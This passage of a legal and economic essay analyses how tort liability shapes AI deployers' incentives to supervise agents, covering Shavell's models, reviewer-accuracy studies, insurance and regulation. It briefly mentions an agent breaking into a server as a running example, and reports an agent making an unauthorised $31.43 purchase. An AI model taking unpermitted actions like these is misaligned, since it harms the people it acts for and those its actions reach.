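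A later example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers or to deal with the boredom of watching a car that mostly drives itself.

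In *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*, Lawton and colleagues (2024) argue that a doctor who makes the final decision on an AI system's recommendation may be held liable for the system's errors. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, examined this risk with researchers from York and Bradford in *Avoiding the AI "Off-Switch"* (2025). They recommended that AI tools give clinicians information instead of telling them what to do.

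A hospital that keeps a reviewer only to take the blame would not save much money. If the reviewer carelessly approves a scan with an obvious tumour, the hospital is vicariously liable, because the patient can now point to a careless human, which she could not do when the agent worked alone. If the hospital allows the reviewer ten seconds for each scan, the patient can also argue that the hospital was negligent in arranging the review that way.

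Outsourcing the review could protect a deployer from liability more effectively if it owes no non-delegable duty. Suppose the firm in the server case pays an outside company to approve its agent's riskier actions, and someone there carelessly approves the break-in. The firm would not ordinarily be liable for that person's carelessness if it had chosen the company with reasonable care and set up its own systems sensibly.

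### Chains of agents and vendors

An agent may pass part of its task to another company's agent, which may pass part of it to a third. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, points out that perhaps no human chose that combination of agents. The deployer may not know which agents took part, and few systems record the messages between them.

This makes the cost harder to recover. A hospital that has broken its own duty to a patient has to compensate her regardless of which agent went wrong. To claim contribution, it then has to find out which company was at fault, and it may have no contract with that company. The chain is a bigger problem for victims such as the cloud provider, who may have no good claim against the deployer and would then have to trace the fault themselves before recovering anything.

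Srinivasan would require a log every time one agent hands work to another, and an identity for each agent that links it to its developer. Srinivasan would also have legislators decide in advance how the companies share liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the agent coordinating the others is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise. The logs would be useful under any liability rule, though they would not show whether a company had been careless. The presumption would give the victim someone to sue, but it could be hard on a developer whose agent chose a reputable company's agent that then failed.

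### Taking liability off the user by law

Britain has legislated to protect some users of autonomous machines. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. Instead, a company approved by the government is responsible for how the car drives. The person must still take over when the car gives proper warning, and remains responsible for things like insurance.

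That immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the car's insurer pay people injured while the car is driving itself, whether or not anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

*Whodunit?*, a 2026 student comment by Pearson in the Arizona State Law Journal, proposes a broader "negligence shield" for people who use AI. If an AI model commits what would be a tort or crime, the user would be liable only if the claimant proved that the user was at least reckless, meaning that the user thought of the possible harm and ignored it. Pearson wants to protect people like an elderly blogger who repeats a defamatory claim that an AI system invented, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved.

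The shield would not protect users who have expertise in AI, who have already seen the same model do something similar, or who deliberately chose a model obviously designed to be dangerous. Liability would move to the developer or, if a different company marketed the model, to that company. Pearson argues that these companies can prevent accidents most cheaply because they understand the technology and can train users, whereas worried users could protect themselves only by avoiding many harmless uses.

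This argument is reasonable when applied to the blogger, but much weaker for an organisation that lets an agent act unsupervised. The chemical company decides which valves the agent can open and whether an operator watches it, and no developer can make those decisions as cheaply. Pearson rejects a comparison with non-delegable duties because users do not usually ask a system like ChatGPT to look after somebody else, but the hospital has asked its system to look after its patients.

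The exception for expertise would also favour organisations that know less about AI. A hospital could lose the shield by employing an AI specialist, but might keep it if nobody on its staff understood its agent. Pearson would let developers solve this with a compulsory tutorial, since a user who has completed it knows enough to lose the protection. Pearson calls this "an easy out" for the developer. Every developer would have a reason to add a tutorial, and users who clicked through it would again be liable for negligence, even if they had learned nothing.

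Pearson also doesn't specify what a claimant would have to prove against the developer. If the claimant had to prove negligence, someone injured by a careless deployer could have no claim when the developer had been careful. The 2018 Act avoids this for people hit by self-driving cars by requiring an insurer to pay them first. Pearson's shield has no equivalent requirement, so the injured person could bear a loss that the deployer could have prevented.

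## How each liability rule changes the incentive to supervise

A deployer has less reason to prevent losses if the law makes injured people bear them. Economists study this effect by comparing what a firm pays under each liability rule with what its choices cost everybody. Much of the analysis comes from the American economist Steven Shavell. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how well the two rules encourage people to reduce accident losses, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the research that followed.

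In Shavell's model, the more a firm spends on care, the less likely an accident becomes. If x is the spending, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm it would cause, the expected harm is p(x)h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. The firm chooses the level that minimises its own costs, which depend on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

### How much to review

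Suppose a deployer's AI agent could cause an accident that would cost other people £2 million. The deployer can leave the agent unsupervised, have staff check a sample of its work, or have them check all of it.

| Review | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 2% | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Sampling | £10,000 | 1% | £20,000 | £30,000 |
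| Full review | £45,000 | 0.4% | £8,000 | £53,000 |

Sampling has the lowest total of review costs and expected harm. Full review would cost £35,000 more than sampling and prevent only £12,000 more in expected harm. Herbosch (2025) similarly argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that deployers could avoid harm by checking every output by hand, but the agent would then be much less useful to them.

Under strict liability, the deployer pays for both the review and the harm. Its costs are the totals in the last column, so it chooses sampling. Under negligence, the result depends on what courts count as reasonable care. If they correctly decide that sampling is enough, a deployer that samples pays £10,000 for review and owes nothing if an accident happens. A deployer that reviews nothing faces £40,000 in expected damages, so it again does better to sample.

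The remaining £20,000 of expected harm falls on the deployer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence. Negligence is also harder for courts to apply, because they have to work out the right level of review and find out what the deployer did. Under strict liability they need to know only what harm the agent caused.

Shavell's comparison assumes that nobody is averse to risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. In practice, strict liability probably produces more claims, but each negligence claim costs more because the parties argue about fault. The example also assumes that victims cannot prevent the accident. That is true of the patient in the hospital case and the residents in the chlorine case, but the cloud provider in the server case can improve its security. Shavell shows that strict liability gives such victims a reason to take care only if their own carelessness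 can defeat their claim.

### Whether to use the agent at all

Suppose the agent is worth £25,000 a year to the deployer, before it pays for review or damages. Even with sampling, the agent costs society £30,000, so using it loses £5,000 overall. A strictly liable deployer would bear that loss, so it would not use the agent. Under negligence, the deployer pays only for the sampling and gains £15,000, while the victims bear £20,000 of expected harm. Negligence therefore leads deployers to take the right level of care but use agents too much.

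Weil relies on this difference when he argues for strict liability for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it negligent to carry on an activity at all. He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball had hit a woman. Lord Reid said in that case that if cricket on a certain ground creates a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan concedes that courts would not examine a driver's choice of a longer, prettier route, but says social norms do not excuse releasing a dangerous AI system in the same way.

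This reply works for severe dangers. A court might well decide that nobody should let an agent control chlorine valves if no precaution makes it safe. It is much less likely to decide that a deployer was negligent to use a well-supervised office agent that did £5,000 more harm than good.

Herbosch also prefers negligence for deployers, and argues that AI agents are similar enough economically to other complex products that tort law needs only adjustments. For a deployer that fully understands a simple tool, the duty of care might come close to strict liability.

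Part of Herbosch's analysis supports a stricter rule. Patients who do not know that an AI system is involved cannot protect themselves, so making them bear the loss does nothing to prevent it. Herbosch still rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible, and shares Ramakrishnan's worry about discouraging uses that benefit outsiders, such as drug research that helps future patients. That worry seems weaker for a firm's office agent, since the firm gets most of the benefit. Compulsory insurance or subsidies could spread part of the cost of accidents across society.

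### Replacing an employee

A deployer often has to choose between an agent and a person. Suppose an employee costs £100,000 a year and carelessly causes £20,000 of expected harm, while an agent costs £90,000, including sensible supervision, and causes £40,000 of expected harm. The employee is the better choice for society because the total cost is £120,000, compared with £130,000 for the agent.

The firm is vicariously liable for the employee, so it pays the full £120,000. If it uses an agent instead, and chooses and supervises it carefully, it pays only £90,000. This difference in liability saves the firm £30,000 if it automates the job, even though the total cost rises by £10,000 and the people who are hurt get nothing.

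A court could use negligence law to remove the discount, by treating the decision to replace the employee as careless. Keeping the employee would have cost another £10,000 and prevented £20,000 of harm, so the Learned Hand test would require it. But the claimant would have to prove both error rates, and few courts have experience telling a business that it should have kept its staff. It would be simpler to make the firm liable for the agent's errors as it is for the employee's. Stricter liability for agents than for people would create the opposite problem, as with the hospital that could pay less in damages by going back to less accurate radiologists.

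A non-delegable duty removes part of the discount. It resembles strict liability, but only for careless performance. Suppose a hospital uses the agent in the table for work covered by such a duty, and a careful doctor would have avoided 60% of the harm, whatever the level of review. If courts treat the agent's substandard work as a breach, the hospital pays £22,000 with sampling, made up of £10,000 for the sampling and £12,000 in expected damages. With no review it would pay £24,000 in expected damages, so it has a reason to sample even if no patient could prove that nobody had checked the agent.

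At a cost of £22,000, the hospital would still use an agent worth £25,000 and leave its patients with £8,000 of expected harm. It would stop using the agent only if careless performance caused more than three quarters of the harm. If courts instead require proof that a person was careless, and the developer was careful, the non-delegable duty adds nothing to the hospital's ordinary liability for negligence.

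### What a victim can prove

Negligence gives deployers the right incentive only if victims can usually prove their case. Suppose victims can prove that review was missing in only one out of every five cases where it was. A deployer that reviews nothing then faces £8,000 in expected damages, which is less than the £10,000 cost of sampling. Skipping review is cheaper whenever the chance of proof is below 25%.

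The need to prove causation can weaken the incentive further. Sampling halves the number of accidents, so when an unsupervised agent causes one, the chance that sampling would have prevented it is exactly 50%. Civil courts normally require more than 50%. If nothing distinguishes one accident from another, every claimant loses and the deployer saves the £10,000. Shavell points out that a fixed threshold of this kind can leave an injurer with no reason to reduce a risk.

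Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability. The deployer would pay half of each loss, or £20,000 a year on average, and would go back to sampling. Herbosch suggests extending the "loss of chance" doctrine, which some American courts use in medical cases, to harm from AI. English law offers less support for this. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused by three to two to compensate a cancer patient for a reduced chance of survival after a negligent delay in diagnosis.

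Another answer is to increase the damages. Shavell shows that if an injurer pays in only one case out of five, multiplying the damages by five restores the incentive. Here the deployer would owe £10 million for a £2 million accident. But English courts rarely award more than compensation. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and not every firm that saves money on review has behaved outrageously.

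### Deployers that cannot pay

A deployer is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it might owe. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that a firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because it can lose only what it has.

Suppose the deployer has £800,000 and no insurance. Under strict liability, reviewing nothing costs it an average of £16,000 a year, which is 2% of its assets. Sampling costs £18,000, made up of £10,000 for the reviews and an average of £8,000 in remaining liability. The deployer therefore reviews nothing, although the agent could do £2 million of damage. Under well-judged negligence, the same deployer samples, because sampling costs £10,000 and removes the liability. Strict liability stops giving the deployer a financial reason to sample when its assets fall below £1 million, and negligence does so when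 they fall below £500,000.

Low assets can also reverse strict liability's advantage over negligence in the decision whether to use the agent. If the agent is worth £25,000, the firm with £800,000 in assets uses it under either rule. Society loses £5,000 under negligence, where the firm reviews a sample, and £15,000 under strict liability, where it reviews nothing.

Ramakrishnan uses this reasoning to defend a negligence rule for developers, whose models might cause more harm than any company could pay for. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good safety practices might save it from insolvency. He also warns that a developer awaiting a ruinous judgment has little left to lose and may take further risks to try to earn enough to survive.

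A chemical company with one plant might be unable to compensate a whole town. Many deployers of AI agents are small, so a much smaller accident can leave them unable to pay. A larger group could also limit what it pays by putting its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets, if courts respect the separation between the companies.

### Reasons not to look

In the basic model, the deployer already knows the risks. In practice, the deployer has to look for them, and what it finds can help people sue it. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because the results can show that a product caused harm and that the company knew it might. Evidence that the company knew can lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and chemicals have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators make them test their products.

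Strict liability would not remove a developer's incentive to make harm hard to trace. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that can offer a model through its own servers, which can log each use, or publish it for anyone to download. If criminals attack someone using a downloaded copy, the victim may never be able to prove which model the criminals used. A strictly liable developer therefore has a reason to publish the model for download, even though that is riskier. It has the same reason under negligence, but a jury may hold the choice against it.

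A deployer has a similar reason to get rid of its logs. Suppose it is strictly liable, and sampling leaves records that let every victim trace the harm to the agent. Its total cost with sampling is £30,000. With no review, it would pay £40,000 if every victim could still trace the harm, so it would save money by not reviewing if more than a quarter of the harm went untraced.

This might happen in hospitals. If software misses a cancer on a scan and the cancer appears a year later, the patient may never learn of the error unless the hospital checks old scans. English hospitals must tell patients about serious safety incidents, but only once the hospital knows of them.

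Herbosch argues that deployers still have a reason to keep their logs, because a deployer that did not monitor its agent may struggle to show that it was careful if other evidence suggests it was not. This is a good reason for a deployer that supervises well, but one that supervises badly may be better off with no record than with an incriminating one.

Negligence can also encourage token review. Suppose a deployer pays someone £3,000 a year to approve everything the agent does, which prevents no harm. If a court mistakes this for proper review, the deployer saves £7,000. Under strict liability, it would waste the £3,000 because it would still pay for all the harm. Shavell argues more generally that negligence cannot properly control parts of a person's care that courts cannot observe, and a reviewer's attention is one of them.

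### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Even diligent reviewers may miss many of an AI system's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

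Explaining an AI model's predictions may not do much to help people catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases to diagnose. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI help. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model reduced their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model made no significant difference.

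Reviewers also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When some of them read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. If reviewing an agent's work is similar, the few mistakes of a very reliable agent may be the hardest to catch.

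Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them where the AI was better. If a hospital's agent reads scans better than its doctors do, letting the doctors overrule it freely could therefore make the hospital's results worse.

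These experiments mostly tested people making judgments with advice from an AI system. Someone who watches an agent break into a server may recognise the problem more easily than someone looking for a faint shadow on a scan. Still, the results suggest that courts should ask how many mistakes a review process catches, not just whether it exists. In the numerical example, sampling is worth its £10,000 cost only if it prevents at least a quarter of the accidents.

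Deployers can measure how well their reviewers catch mistakes. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to test screeners and keep them alert, and a deployer could likewise insert known mistakes into the work its reviewers check. The results would give a court better evidence of supervision than a list of approvals.

### Whether liability makes organisations more careful

There is little direct evidence about AI deployers, but studies of other industries suggest that firms respond to liability. Akey and Appel (2021) studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from liability for their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production.

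Companies may also restructure to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that the incentive to avoid large, long-term liabilities increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This supports the worry about judgment-proof subsidiaries, though the effect of liability is hard to separate from other influences on the number of small companies.

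Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether liability improves patient outcomes. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the American military health system, where active-duty patients could not sue over treatment at military hospitals but other patients could. Doctors provided about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending, when they were immune from suit, and patients did not do measurably worse. Kessler and McClellan (1996) found that limits on malpractice liability cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. But Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable hospital complications gradually became more common in five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005.

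Shavell's model offers one explanation for wasted care. If courts sometimes mistake good care for bad, it can be worth taking more care than the law requires to avoid being held liable. A hospital worried about such mistakes might order a second review of every scan even if reviewing a sample would be enough. The pollution study may be a better guide to how most deployers behave, because a company keeps what it saves on review, as it does with savings on pollution control.

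### Ways to strengthen the incentive

The simplest answer to missing logs is for a court to presume that the deployer did no review and that proper review would have prevented the accident. Expected damages without review would return to £40,000, and sampling would again be cheaper. Herbosch notes that the shifted burden of proof in the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have encouraged careful record-keeping, and suggests treating logging as part of reasonable care instead. Neither measure would expose token review, because it still produces good records.

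Ramakrishnan considers extra damages for a developer that harms someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the risk, or did not hire independent experts to look for such risks. Legislators could apply the same idea to large deployers, but it would be excessive for a small office, which is unlikely to hire outside auditors for a program that fetches files.

These measures do not help if the deployer cannot pay. Shavell explains that such firms often do not insure voluntarily because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. For a firm with £800,000 that bought £2 million of cover, that part would be 60%. Legislators could make insurance compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe it. The table shows this firm's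 costs under strict liability, with a premium equal to the expected claims, and under a yearly charge that replaces liability.

| Measure | Cost with no review | Cost with sampling | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | £16,000 | £18,000 | No review |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can check the review | £40,000 | £30,000 | Sampling |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer cannot check | £40,000 | £50,000 | No review |
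| Yearly charge equal to the expected harm | £40,000 | £30,000 | Sampling |

In the third row, the insurer assumes that nobody reviews the agent and charges £40,000 either way, so sampling would only add to the firm's costs. Insurance can make a richer firm less careful. Without insurance, a deployer with £1.5 million would sample, because sampling costs it £25,000 and no review costs it £30,000. If it had to buy full cover from an insurer that could not check whether it sampled, it would stop.

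There is evidence for both effects. Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers provide financial security against environmental damage. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better records. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), by contrast, found that wider car insurance coverage in the United States led to more traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. For AI agents, the effect depends largely on whether insurers can inspect logs and test reviewers, and on whether they will offer cover at all, since many now want to exclude AI.

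A law could instead ban deployers with too few assets, but it would also stop some useful deployments. If an agent were worth £50,000 to the firm with £800,000, society would gain £10,000 even with no review. A yearly charge for the expected harm avoids this problem, because a firm that could not afford to pay for an accident can often afford the charge. But the authorities would have to estimate the risk for every deployer, and the charge would not compensate anyone unless the authorities spent the money on compensation.

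*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary tort liability with two alternatives, one of which gives companies immunity if they accept independent audits and disclose information about their practices. This would remove much of their reason to avoid looking for problems. For a deployer, though, it works rather like negligence with an auditor in place of the court, and an auditor whom the deployer pays may be too willing to accept token review.

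The other alternative is a no-fault fund that compensates victims quickly, which would suit losses too small to justify a lawsuit. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission in 2025, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before such purchases. Hardly anyone would sue over that sum, so liability gives companies little reason to prevent such mistakes even if they happen to thousands of people. A fund would give them a reason only if each company's contributions rose with the harm its agents caused.

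Regulators can also require review before anyone is hurt, as the EU AI Act will for high-risk systems. This works on judgment-proof firms and does not depend on victims' evidence. Its weakness, Shavell argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), is that regulators do not know enough about each firm. If sampling cost a particular deployer £25,000 instead of £10,000, the total cost to society would be £45,000 with review and £40,000 without it, but a general rule would still require review. Shavell concludes that using both regulation and liability is usually better than relying on either alone. A regulator can set a modest minimum for everyone, and liability can give firms that know their risks a reason to do more.

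Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion about developers but argues it more urgently, saying the law should require companies that build the newest models to investigate their risks and let independent experts check that they do. Such requirements are less urgent for hospitals and chemical plants, which already have safety regulators who understand the work. Nobody inspects an ordinary office that gives an agent its passwords, so the office's incentive to supervise the agent comes mostly from liability and any requirements its insurer sets.
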